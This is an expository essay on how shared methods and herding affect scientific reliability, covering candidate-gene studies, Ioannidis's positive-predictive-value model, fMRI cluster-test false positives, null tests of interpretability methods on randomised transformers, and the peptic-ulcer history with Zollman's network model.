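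Hypotheses like these might be true, and Border's study did not test all of them. But each extra condition gives researchers more chances to find something by luck. Dividing people into two groups by each of four factors (the duration of the stress, its type, how recent it was and the person's sex) creates 16 subgroups. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a gene with no effect would produce 0.8 significant results on average. The large effects in the original literature were almost certainly false positives, and those studies could not have reliably found a smaller effect in some subgroup, if one exists.

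### The chance that a positive finding is true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out how often we should expect a positive result to be right. Let $R$ be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that researchers in a field test, which is the same as the prior odds. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a false hypothesis passes the test. Let $\beta$ be the chance that a true one fails it, so that $1-\beta$ is the study's power. The probability that a positive finding is true, called the positive predictive value, is

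$$\text{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{R - \beta R + \alpha}$$

Suppose one gene is involved for every hundred that are not, so $R$ is 0.01, and studies have 20 percent power and use the 5 percent threshold. If researchers test 100 true hypotheses and 10,000 false ones, they get 20 correct positives and 500 false ones, so a positive finding is true about 4 percent of the time. *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) points out that this is the odds form of Bayes' theorem with a likelihood ratio of $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, which is 4 here. A positive finding multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by four, but those odds were very low to begin with.

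Actual results in genetics have been about this bad. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of the links at least three times, and only six of those (3.6 percent) replicated consistently. Some of the other 160 may have been real effects that small studies kept missing.

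Ioannidis then considered what happens when $n$ teams test the same hypothesis independently and the outside world hears only that at least one of them found an effect. The formula becomes

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{R(1-\beta^n)}{R + 1 - (1-\alpha)^n - R\beta^n}$$

When ten teams test the hypothesis and the other numbers stay the same, the chance that at least one team gets a positive result is 89 percent if the hypothesis is true and 40 percent if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2.2, and the finding is true about 2 percent of the time. With fifty teams the ratio is 1.08, so a report that some team has found an effect is almost no evidence that the effect is real. Ioannidis concluded that the hotter a scientific field is, the less likely its findings are to be true.

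### Why extra teams do not have to make things worse

The ten teams have collected ten times as much data as one team, so it would be strange if an outsider learned less from them. The loss occurs because the outsider hears about the positives and doesn't know how many other teams tried. If all ten teams report, and $k$ of them have positive results, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\right)^{10-k}$$

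Each positive result multiplies the odds by 4, and each negative one multiplies them by about 0.84. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the possibilities look like this:

| Positive results out of ten | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 19 | 16% |
| 4 | 91 | 48% |
| 5 | 434 | 81% |

Two positive results from ten teams are about as strong evidence for the hypothesis as one positive result from a team working alone. One positive result from ten teams is slight evidence against it, because a true hypothesis would produce two on average. Someone who hears only that "at least one" team succeeded can't tell whether one team did or five.

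The advantage of full reporting grows with the number of teams. If fifty teams test a true hypothesis, we should expect about ten positive results. That outcome has a likelihood ratio of about 1,080, which would raise the hypothesis's probability from 1 percent to over 90 percent. The full record is therefore much more informative when a subject is popular, though a positive result reported in isolation is much less so. Moonesinghe and colleagues made a similar point about replication. They also calculated that when the prior odds are very low, a few positive results from underpowered studies still leave a claim improbable.

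This calculation assumes that each team runs one test and reports it honestly, which can't be true of the 5-HTTLPR studies. If the gene has no effect, about 22 of 450 studies should have been positive by chance, but Slate Star Codex reports that most were. For chance and unpublished failures alone to explain this, there would have to be about 4,000 unreported negative tests. A team can run dozens of tests on one set of participants by trying different outcomes, subgroups and definitions of stress, which makes that number more plausible.

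Ioannidis represents this kind of flexibility, along with other biases, by a number $u$. It is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but end up as positive findings anyway. The likelihood ratio of a positive finding is then

$$\frac{1-\beta+u\beta}{\alpha+u(1-\alpha)}$$

If $u$ is 0.3 (an invented figure) and the other numbers stay the same, the ratio is 1.3, and a positive finding is true 1.3 percent of the time. More teams don't help much if they all share this habit. Publishing every paper wouldn't fix the problem either, because the discarded analyses never become papers.

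Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but considered Ioannidis's argument partly circular. In his model, no study can provide more than modest evidence, so most findings come out as probably false. With $u$ at 0.3, the ratio can never exceed 3, even for a study large enough to detect every true effect. The model also treats a p-value of 0.049 and one of 0.000001 as the same positive result. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that other critics found its assumptions too pessimistic. These are good objections to the claim that most research is false, but they matter less for candidate genes, where the studies were small, the prior odds were low, and many of the p-values were unremarkable.

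### Measuring popularity against reliability

Ioannidis derived the effect of popularity from a model, and he acknowledged that popularity could have the opposite effect in practice, since a popular field may attract larger studies and better standards. Two later projects each measured the effect by comparing thousands of published claims in molecular biology with the results of automated experiments that test many possibilities at once.

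Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009), in *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*, studied published claims that two yeast proteins interact. Some of these proteins appear in far more papers than others. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann used software to extract more than 60,000 claims of interaction, about more than 30,000 different pairs, from titles and abstracts, then checked whether large-scale experiments had detected the same interactions. These experiments make many errors, but they test nearly all pairs together, so their error rate doesn't depend on how popular a protein is.

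They fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w} = a + b\,\ln(P_1 P_2)$$

where $w$ is the probability that an experiment confirms the claim, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are how often the two proteins appear in the literature. A negative $b$ means that claims about popular proteins hold up less often.

For individual statements, $b$ was −0.020, so making both proteins ten times as popular lowers the odds of confirmation by about 9 percent. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann suggest that competition may tempt researchers to adjust their analyses until they get a positive result. They then counted each pair once if it appeared anywhere in the literature, which matches Ioannidis's case where at least one of many teams gets a positive result. Here $b$ was −0.20, and the same increase in popularity lowers the odds by about 60 percent. Popularity therefore had a much larger effect when a pair needed to be reported only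 once to count, as the model of many teams predicts.

The popularity of an individual claim had the opposite effect. Experiments confirmed 8 percent of the interactions that appeared fewer than three times in the literature, and up to 40 percent of those that appeared more than 50 times. It therefore matters whether many papers report the same finding or only share a subject, because a hundred papers on one protein may each make a different claim that nobody has repeated.

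Pfeiffer and Hoffmann point out that researchers who study a popular protein closely may discover real interactions that occur only under special conditions, which a large-scale experiment would miss. Some true claims about popular proteins would then look false. They doubt that this explains the whole decline, but they can't tell from their data how much it explains.

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, asked whether it matters who repeats a finding. They compared 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular human gene with results from a programme in which robots had measured the effects of thousands of compounds. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' result went in the same direction. Overall, 56 percent of the claims replicated, compared with the roughly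 50 percent expected from guessing.

The rest of their analysis covered effects that appeared consistently across different conditions in the robots' experiments. Here too, claims with more support in the literature replicated more often. Those with very strong support, from about seven papers on average, replicated 45.5 percent more often than chance, compared with 19 percent more often for those with low support, nearly all of which came from a single paper.

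The value of wide support for a claim depended on the community that produced it. For 2,493 claims with more than one published finding, the researchers measured how centralized each community was, meaning how far a few authors dominated the papers. The odds of replication for claims from the most centralized communities were 0.36 times the odds for claims from the least centralized. If 75 percent of claims from the least centralized communities replicated (an invented figure), about 52 percent from the most centralized ones would. A widely supported claim from a very centralized community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. Claims were more likely to replicate when the supporting papers had different authors, used different methods and cited different earlier work, but these factors overlapped so much that the study couldn't separate their effects well.

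The researchers also found that pairs of papers with an author in common agreed about the direction of an effect 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for pairs with no common author. But agreement between papers with a common author predicted the robots' results less well than agreement between papers without one, which fits the earlier calculation about correlated errors.

The study is observational, so something else about centralized communities might explain the result. For instance, a few specialists may dominate a topic because its experiments are difficult, and difficult experiments may replicate less often whoever does them. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions, which partly addresses this problem. Centralization in their sense also differs from concentration on a method, because many independent groups can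 use the same method.

A third study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021), is often cited alongside these but measures citations, not reliability. It analysed 90 million papers. According to *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, it found that as a field grows, new papers attract relatively less attention and established work becomes harder to challenge. This doesn't show that large fields are wrong more often, but if the finding is right, researchers in a large field may be slow to notice errors. The history of 5-HTTLPR fits this pattern. The first failure to replicate the interaction with stress came out in 2005 and Risch's negative meta-analysis in 2009, and new studies of the gene continued to appear even after Border's.

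### Genome-wide studies, a concentration that proved reliable

Geneticists who study depression have since concentrated on a different method, the genome-wide association study, and its findings have held up much better. Researchers measure common variants across the whole genome, usually millions, and test each one for a link with the disorder, rather than choosing a gene in advance.

If a genome-wide study tested a million variants that had no effect, about 50,000 would pass the 5 percent threshold. But because everyone knows roughly how many tests such a study involves, researchers can correct for them. They divide 0.05 by a million and accept only p-values below 0.00000005. Suppose one variant in 10,000 is truly involved and a study has 20 percent power to detect it at this threshold. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is then 0.2 divided by 0.00000005, or 4 million, and the odds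 that the finding is true are 400 to 1. These odds are better than in the candidate-gene example only because the threshold is stricter, since the power is the same and the prior odds are a hundred times worse.

It also limits what flexible analysis can do. A researcher who tries ten versions of an analysis has a fair chance of moving a p-value from 0.2 to 0.04, but almost no chance of moving it to 0.00000005.

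The strict threshold requires very large samples. For 80 percent power, detecting the variant that multiplies the odds of depression by 1.044 takes about 34,000 people at the usual threshold and about 170,000 at the strict one. No single laboratory could recruit that many, so research groups combined their data. The 2018 study that reported this variant had 135,458 people with depression and 344,901 without. Concentration was useful here because the method needed it. Five hundred teams with a thousand participants each could together detect effects that none of them could have detected alone.

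Border's team also tested the 16 strongest results from the consortium's data in the UK Biobank, using people who weren't part of the original study. Three replicated, which is within the range of two to seven that the team expected if all 16 were real, because the effects are so small. If none were real, the expected number was 0.05. Assuming the typical power of 14 percent for each variant, three replications out of 16 are more than 10,000 times as likely if all the effects are real as if none are.

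The same paper gives an example of why this step is needed. One of the 18 candidate genes, DRD2, passed a genome-wide threshold in the consortium's data but showed no effect in the UK Biobank. Neil Risch, who led the negative 2009 meta-analysis, says in UCSF's *Depression Gene Risk Doubted* (2009) that genome-wide studies give more reliable findings than candidate-gene studies did, but that their positive findings still need careful validation.

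Geneticists had recognised the need for replication much earlier. Moonesinghe and colleagues describe a 1999 editorial in which the journal *Nature Genetics* complained about associations nobody could repeat. The journal asked authors for either a replication in an independent sample or physiological evidence that the variant does something. The second option was too generous, as the serotonin gene shows. Researchers had plenty of evidence that 5-HTTLPR affects the gene's activity, and they soon had studies of its effects on the brain as well. But a variant can have real effects in cells without detectably affecting depression.

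Researchers may have moved to genome-wide studies for much the same reasons that others had taken up candidate-gene studies. Shared data and software were available, prominent researchers had endorsed the method, and journal editors wanted the results. But even those who joined only because the method was fashionable had to meet the same significance threshold and have their results checked in new data. Herding affects which questions researchers ask, but it does less harm to the answers when false claims have little chance of passing such tests. An outsider could therefore trust the published associations without knowing why researchers had chosen the method.

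That trust covers only the claim that the associations are real. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* reports that large studies have identified dozens to hundreds of locations in the genome that each affect the risk of depression very slightly. The strongest variant in the study of 480,000 people would raise a 15 percent risk to about 15.6 percent. The finding is reliable, but it would hardly help a doctor decide how to treat a patient.

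## Early brain imaging and errors built into shared tools

Geneticists could trust their shared significance threshold because it screened out false findings as intended. Brain-imaging researchers also relied on shared statistical tools, but for more than twenty years some of the most common let through far more false findings than their users realised.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby nerve cells. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often more than 100,000, and takes a reading from each every few seconds. Researchers first have to correct for head movement, align each brain with a standard template and blur the images slightly to reduce noise. Then they look for voxels whose signal changes when a person does a task. Writing software for all this would take a lab a long time, so most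 labs use one of a few ready-made packages.

In the NISOx blog post *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), the statistician Thomas Nichols published a breakdown of 480 studies from 2010 and 2011 by software package. SPM accounted for 62 percent, FSL for 14 percent and AFNI for 12 percent. The effective number of packages was about 2.3, by the formula used earlier for sparse autoencoders.

### The dead salmon and circular correlations

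Early fMRI studies commonly counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. At that threshold, about 100 of 100,000 voxels would pass by chance. To demonstrate this problem, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead fish while showing it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asking it what each person was feeling. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the 0.001 threshold as part of a cluster of at least three. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none passed, even at a much looser threshold.

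The major packages already included such corrections, so this common error came from how researchers used the software. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, 41 percent of which did not report a formal correction.

Another problem affected studies that linked brain activity to personality. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that prominent studies often reported correlations above 0.8, which is higher than the measurements should allow. Random error weakens correlations. If the true correlation is $\rho$, and $R_b$ and $R_p$ are the reliabilities of the brain and personality measures (the share of their variation that isn't random error), we should expect to observe

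$$r = \rho\sqrt{R_b R_p}$$

With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 (chosen for illustration), even a perfect relationship would give a correlation of only about 0.75.

Vul and colleagues blamed analyses that use the same data twice. A researcher searches the brain for voxels that correlate strongly with a personality score, then reports their average correlation. Suppose a study has 16 people and no voxel is really related to the trait. To reach p < 0.001, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.74 in either direction. About 100 of 100,000 voxels will pass this threshold by chance, and their average strength must exceed 0.74 because the researcher has discarded all the others. Every lab that analysed its data this way would report a strong correlation, so the number of such reports was weak evidence about the brain. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the voxels with one group of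 people and measuring the correlation in another.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. In the example above, a study of 1,000 people would need a correlation of only about 0.10 to reach p < 0.001, so selecting the strongest voxels would exaggerate the correlations much less. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, thought the criticism was overstated and amounted to points that imaging researchers already knew.

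That is not very reassuring, since researchers had published the inflated correlations anyway. In Science News' *Trawling the brain*, the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher calls it a "dirty little secret" that many of the field's published findings were unlikely to replicate. An outsider who judged fMRI by the number of papers would not have known about these doubts.

### False positives in the standard packages

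Correcting for the number of tests helps only if the correction is right. Scans are expensive, so researchers had mostly checked the packages' corrections on simulated data. Labs later began sharing real scans publicly, and Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) could use them to run a better check in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*

They used scans of 396 healthy people who had no task in the scanner. They drew 20 or 40 people at random, pretended they had been doing a task on a set schedule, and used the packages to look for matching activity or for differences between two random groups, so any finding was false. They did this 1,000 times for each combination of settings and counted how often a package reported at least one finding. The rate should have been 5 percent.

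Testing each voxel separately usually kept the rate of false findings at 5 percent or less. But that approach misses many real effects, so most researchers who corrected for multiple tests looked at clusters instead. In a cluster test, the researcher sets a threshold for individual voxels, finds clumps of neighbouring voxels that pass it, and checks whether any clump is larger than chance would produce. With a voxel threshold of 0.01, the packages found false clusters in up to 60 percent of analyses. A threshold of 0.001 brought the rate much closer to 5 percent, though usually still above it. A popular rule of thumb, a threshold of 0.001 with a minimum of ten voxels, produced false findings in 50 to 90 percent of analyses with all but one of the tools.

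All three packages assumed that the similarity between the noise in two voxels falls with distance, following a particular bell-shaped curve, and that noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. Real noise stays similar over longer distances than that curve predicts, so large clumps occur by chance more often than the packages calculated. AFNI also had a programming error that nobody noticed for 15 years.

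A permutation test doesn't need these assumptions. It repeatedly shuffles which people belong to which group and records how large the clusters in the actual data become by chance. The method kept the error rate at 5 percent for comparisons between two groups, though not always for single groups. The choice of test could change a study's conclusion. In data from a real experiment on words and objects, one cluster had a p-value of 0.018 in FSL's standard test and 0.249 in the permutation test.

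Default settings largely determined which labs were most exposed. FSL's default voxel threshold was 0.01, and about 65 percent of the FSL studies in Nichols's breakdown used it. SPM's default was 0.001, and about 70 percent of the SPM studies used that. Most of these researchers had probably not compared the evidence for the two thresholds.

The published version of *Cluster failure* (2016) contained a sentence that seemed to cast doubt on all 40,000 fMRI papers, and the press repeated the number. Nichols, a co-author, said he regretted the sentence, and the journal printed a correction. He estimated that about 15,000 papers had used a corrected cluster test, about 3,500 of them with the worst setting, a threshold of 0.01 or looser. Another 13,000 had made no correction at all. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, later put the number with the worst setting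 at about 2,500 out of 23,000. The papers in these counts are not necessarily wrong, because a strong real effect would survive a better test.

### Why agreement between labs added so little

Suppose several labs use the same package and report the same finding. Let $c$ be the probability that the package has a flaw that would produce this finding in every lab, whether or not the effect is real. If the package is sound, each lab has a chance $\alpha$ of a false positive. To keep things simple, assume that every lab detects a real effect. The likelihood ratio when $n$ labs agree is then

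$$\frac{1}{c + (1-c)\,\alpha^n}$$

If each lab instead uses a different package, and the packages' flaws are unrelated, the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{1}{c + (1-c)\,\alpha}\right)^n$$

With $c$ at 10 percent (an invented figure) and $\alpha$ at 5 percent, the results are:

| Labs that agree | Likelihood ratio, same package | Likelihood ratio, packages with unrelated flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
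| 2 | 9.8 | 48 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 328 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 15,600 |

The ratio for a shared package cannot exceed $1/c$, which is 10 here, no matter how many labs use it. A second lab with an independent tool therefore adds more evidence than a hundred labs with the same one.

The flaw in cluster tests was milder than this. It made false clusters more likely, but in a new group of people a false cluster could appear elsewhere in the brain, so a replication in the same region was still some evidence of a real effect. That evidence was weaker than people assumed, because the false clusters were not spread evenly. In all three packages they were most common in the posterior cingulate, a region towards the back of the brain where the noise is unusually smooth. Switching packages would not have removed this bias, so for this error the effective number of packages was closer to 1 than to 2.3.

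Some scans from Oulu, Finland, had a problem more like the one in the formula. A large vein produced misleading signals in the same place in many people, so analyses of a single group tended to find activity there. Even the permutation test gave too many false positives until Eklund and colleagues changed the test and removed the noise with a program trained on scans from Oulu.

Labs that use different procedures may disagree even about the same data. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes a 2020 project, led by Botvinik-Nezer, in which 70 teams received scans of 108 people making risky decisions. The teams answered nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions, and they did not all reach the same conclusions. If they had all used one software package with identical settings, they would have agreed perfectly,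 because each team would have run the same calculation. That agreement would have looked more convincing than the mixed answers, but an outsider would have learned less from it.

### Errors that better software could not fix

Some mistakes occurred after the statistics were done. In 2006 Russell Poldrack drew attention to one called reverse inference, in which a researcher sees activity in a region and concludes that the person was engaged in a particular mental process. This conclusion is often weak because most regions take part in many processes. Suppose a region is active in 90 percent of experiments on fear and 60 percent of other experiments (invented figures). Activity there has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for fear, which raises a 50 percent probability of fear to only 60 percent. The region is too often active when people are not afraid, and further experiments on fear can't change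 that, however many labs run them.

Studies that link differences between people's brains to differences in their abilities or mental health often had too few participants. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) measured such links in three datasets totaling about 50,000 people. The median brain-imaging study has about 25 participants, and at that size chance can shift a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction. In the team's main dataset, the median correlation was 0.01, only 1 percent were above 0.06, and the largest that replicated was 0.16.

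With fewer than 500 people, a significant link replicated about 5 percent of the time, and with nearly 2,000 it replicated only 25 percent of the time. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.06 after correcting for multiple tests took about 9,500 people. The same lack of statistical power undermined candidate-gene studies.

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that studies can use fewer people if they combine signals from many brain regions into one prediction. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, found that better study design also makes results more replicable. Marek and colleagues exempted research on brain injuries, treatments and changes within one person, where effects are larger.

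### How brain imaging recovered

*Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (Flandin and Friston, 2017) defended SPM by pointing out that cluster tests failed only when researchers set a low voxel threshold. It argued that this limitation was well known and followed from the underlying theory. This largely vindicates the theory, but thousands of papers had still used the low threshold.

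Flandin and Friston also objected that everyone in the original analysis had the same made-up task schedule, so some of the apparent false positives might reflect people really behaving similarly at the same moments. Other critics thought the made-up tasks were unrealistic. Eklund and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in 2018 with two made-up tasks and a different random schedule for each person, but the false-positive rates did not improve.

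By then, researchers could run permutation tests with any of the three packages, and AFNI had an option that models the noise more accurately. The recent study *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease* uses that option with a main threshold of 0.001, though it also reports results at 0.01. Some researchers now vary the analysis on purpose. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) released results from 24 typical procedures applied to data from the same 1,080 people, so that others can see which findings depend on the procedure.

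fMRI is still in use, and Marek and colleagues credit it with well-replicated maps of which brain regions support which abilities. Researchers who adopted it were right that it could reveal brain activity, even though many of the findings they published with it were unreliable.

Concentration probably made the repair easier, since changes to three packages could reach most labs, but it had not led to early detection. Stanford's centre for reproducible neuroscience noted that the field took more than twenty years to discover the flaws, and managed it only because it had large public collections of scans. Thousands of labs had used the packages in that time, but running a package on data where nobody knows the right answer doesn't test the package's accuracy.

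### Interpreting networks that have learned nothing

Interpretability researchers can make the equivalent of a dead salmon by replacing a model's learned numbers with random ones. The randomized model has learned nothing, so if a method finds convincing explanations in it, similar explanations of a trained model are weak evidence about what that model learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

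- The ordinary trained model.
- Three randomised versions. One had entirely new random weights, one kept only the trained word vectors at the model's input and output, and one was the model as it stood before training began.
- A control in which every occurrence of a word received a fresh random vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

They had a language model describe 100 dictionary items from each SAE, then measured how well it could use each description to tell whether highlighted words really activated the item. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for the two versions.

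SAEs can find items in a random network because text has structure before any network processes it. A random network still gives the word "small" a similar vector each time, so an SAE can have an item for "small", and the description of that item will be accurate. The control scores low because it removes that regularity.

A high average score is therefore almost no evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. If fifty teams score their SAEs this way and all report good results, they may be measuring the regularity of language. Their agreement is limited evidence because they share a scoring procedure, just as brain-imaging researchers shared software packages.

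The items themselves did differ. In randomised models, most responded to only one or a few words, even in deep layers. In trained models, items in deeper layers responded to more varied words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may well capture what a trained model has learned, even though the average score doesn't show it. The overlap was also weaker in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer model, and earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

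Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that the problem is much broader. They cite studies in which other popular methods gave plausible results on random networks. These include probes, circuit analysis and attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. They propose running the same method on many randomised copies of a model and comparing the scores. If $B$ is the number of copies and $k$ of them score at least as well as the real model, the p-value is

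$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

Twenty randomised copies are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. Méloux and colleagues tried the test on linear probes, using 100 copies each time. BERT, in the table below, is an older language model.

| What the probe predicted | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive | BERT | Better in every layer | Not significantly better in any layer |
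| The part of speech of each word | BERT | Better | Better only in the middle layers |
| The latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Much better | Better by the final layers |

In the test on places, the randomised copies kept the trained word vectors, which already contained much of the geographic information. A probe on those vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. After the vectors had passed through random layers, a probe still explained about 38 percent.

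### What the null tests leave standing

The result for film reviews weakens the claim that BERT learned to represent sentiment, but it doesn't show that the probe fails to detect positive reviews. A random network scrambles a word like "dreadful" without erasing it, so the probe can learn to recognise the scrambled version. The result also doesn't rule out that BERT learned to represent sentiment, because its later layers showed some sign of doing better than the random copies.

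DeepMind's probe for harmful requests is therefore still a good detector, since it did well on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. If a probe on a random copy of the model did equally well, developers could detect harmful requests without looking inside a trained model.

Some researchers judge methods only by how useful they are and may see no need for such tests. Méloux and colleagues reply that a benchmark of usefulness can also mislead without a proper comparison. They exempt exploratory work, which includes using SAEs to suggest hypotheses but not claiming that the hypotheses are true. The same check would be worth running on the 2026 descriptions of neurons, because a description can pick out the right passages whenever a neuron follows a particular word.

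Passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is correct. Méloux and colleagues give an example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either component is 1. A researcher who disables B finds that A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and might conclude that A is the circuit. Someone who disables A might conclude the same about B. The two explanations are equally simple and both fit perfectly, but each leaves out half of the mechanism. Comparing the network with random copies wouldn't reveal the omission, because most random networks would not reproduce the behaviour.

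To find the mistake, a researcher can set the input to 0 and force A to 1. The network then outputs 1, which the explanation based on B alone does not predict. Neuroscientists can rarely intervene so precisely in a living brain, but interpretability researchers can change any component of a network. In a large model, though, it is hard to know which components to change, because backup pathways may operate only on certain inputs.

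## Peptic ulcers and models of a community that settles too early

Researchers in genetics and brain imaging published many false findings. A field can also make the opposite mistake of dropping a correct idea. This is harder to notice, because researchers mostly stop collecting evidence about an idea once they drop it. The standard example is the cause of peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. For much of the twentieth century doctors blamed ulcers on stomach acid, but the main cause turned out to be a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*.

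### From bacteria to acid and back

Two bacteriologists, Bottcher and Letulle, proposed in 1875 that bacteria cause ulcers, at about the time that others began to suspect acid. Over the next two decades, researchers saw spiral-shaped bacteria in the stomachs of humans, dogs and cats. Doctors found in 1915 that antacids relieved the symptoms of ulcers, and in 1951 one doctor reported treating ulcers with an antibiotic.

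In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a leading American gastroenterologist, published a study that seemed to settle the matter. According to *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021), he examined 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no bacteria in their stomach linings. He concluded that the bacteria earlier researchers had seen were contamination.

The problem with Palmer's study was his stain. Researchers stain tissue to make bacteria visible under a microscope, and Šešelja and Straßer point out in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that the stain he used is excellent for showing tissue structure but poor for showing this bacterium. A silver stain would have revealed it. If a stain misses the bacterium, a negative result is about as likely whether or not the bacterium is there, so the likelihood ratio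 is close to 1 whether the study has 10 patients or 1,180.

Meanwhile, the acid theory had successes. Surgeons could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and drugs later reduced acid without surgery. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* reports that reducing acid healed more than 90 percent of ulcers, compared with about 30 percent for a placebo. This was good evidence that acid matters, but much weaker evidence against bacteria, because acid can keep a sore open whatever started it. By 1978, gastroenterologists were reporting that ulcers came back when patients stopped treatment, which is what we'd expect if the drugs left the cause in place.

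A few doctors kept trying the alternative. John Lykoudis, in Greece, began giving his ulcer patients antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren, who did use a silver stain, saw the bacteria in a human stomach. Most specialists didn't believe Warren and his colleague Barry Marshall at first. In frustration, Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Other groups then replicated their findings, and Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

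The philosopher Kevin Zollman considers this a case in which each scientist behaved sensibly and the community still went wrong. The scientists had read Palmer's large, careful study, which found no bacteria, and the reports that did find bacteria were smaller. Zollman thinks the community went wrong because Palmer's result reached and convinced almost everyone at once.

### A model with two treatments

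In 2007 Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, used a model by two economists, Bala and Goyal, to study how this can happen. It is a bandit model, meaning that people choose among options of unknown quality and learn about an option only when someone tries it. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with doctors and drugs:

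1. Every doctor knows that drug A works half the time. Drug B is new. It works either slightly more often, with probability $0.5 + \epsilon$, or slightly less often, with probability $0.5 - \epsilon$.
2. Each doctor starts with a randomly chosen degree of belief that B is the better drug.
3. In each round, doctors who think B is probably better give it to $n$ patients, and the others give their patients A.
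4. Each doctor sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and updates by Bayes' theorem.
5. The rounds continue until every doctor uses A or every doctor is nearly certain that B is better.

If $s$ of $n$ patients recover on drug B, the odds that B is better change by the factor

$$\left(\frac{0.5+\epsilon}{0.5-\epsilon}\right)^{2s-n}$$

Results from drug A change nothing, since everyone already knows how well it works.

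The doctors never use the drug they think is worse just to learn more about it. Zollman thinks this assumption is realistic because scientists get jobs and grants for present success, and because each would rather leave the risky experiments to someone else.

### One unlucky clinic

Suppose there are four clinics, called North, East, South and West, and drug B really is better, with a success rate of 60 percent. The doctors know only that the rate is either 60 or 40 percent, so each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. All four clinics start out leaning towards B, and each gives it to ten patients. (All the numbers are invented.)

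North is unlucky and gets only three successes. If every clinic sees every result, they all learn that B worked for 19 of 40 patients, which multiplies the odds by $1.5^{-2}$, or 0.44. If each clinic hears only from its neighbours on the compass, South never hears about North's bad result.

| Clinic | Belief that B is better, at the start | Successes out of 10 | Belief afterwards, if all clinics share | Belief afterwards, if only neighbours share |
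|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 55% | 3 | 35% | 19% |
| East | 60% | 5 | 40% | 40% |
| South | 65% | 6 | 45% | 81% |
| West | 60% | 5 | 40% | 40% |

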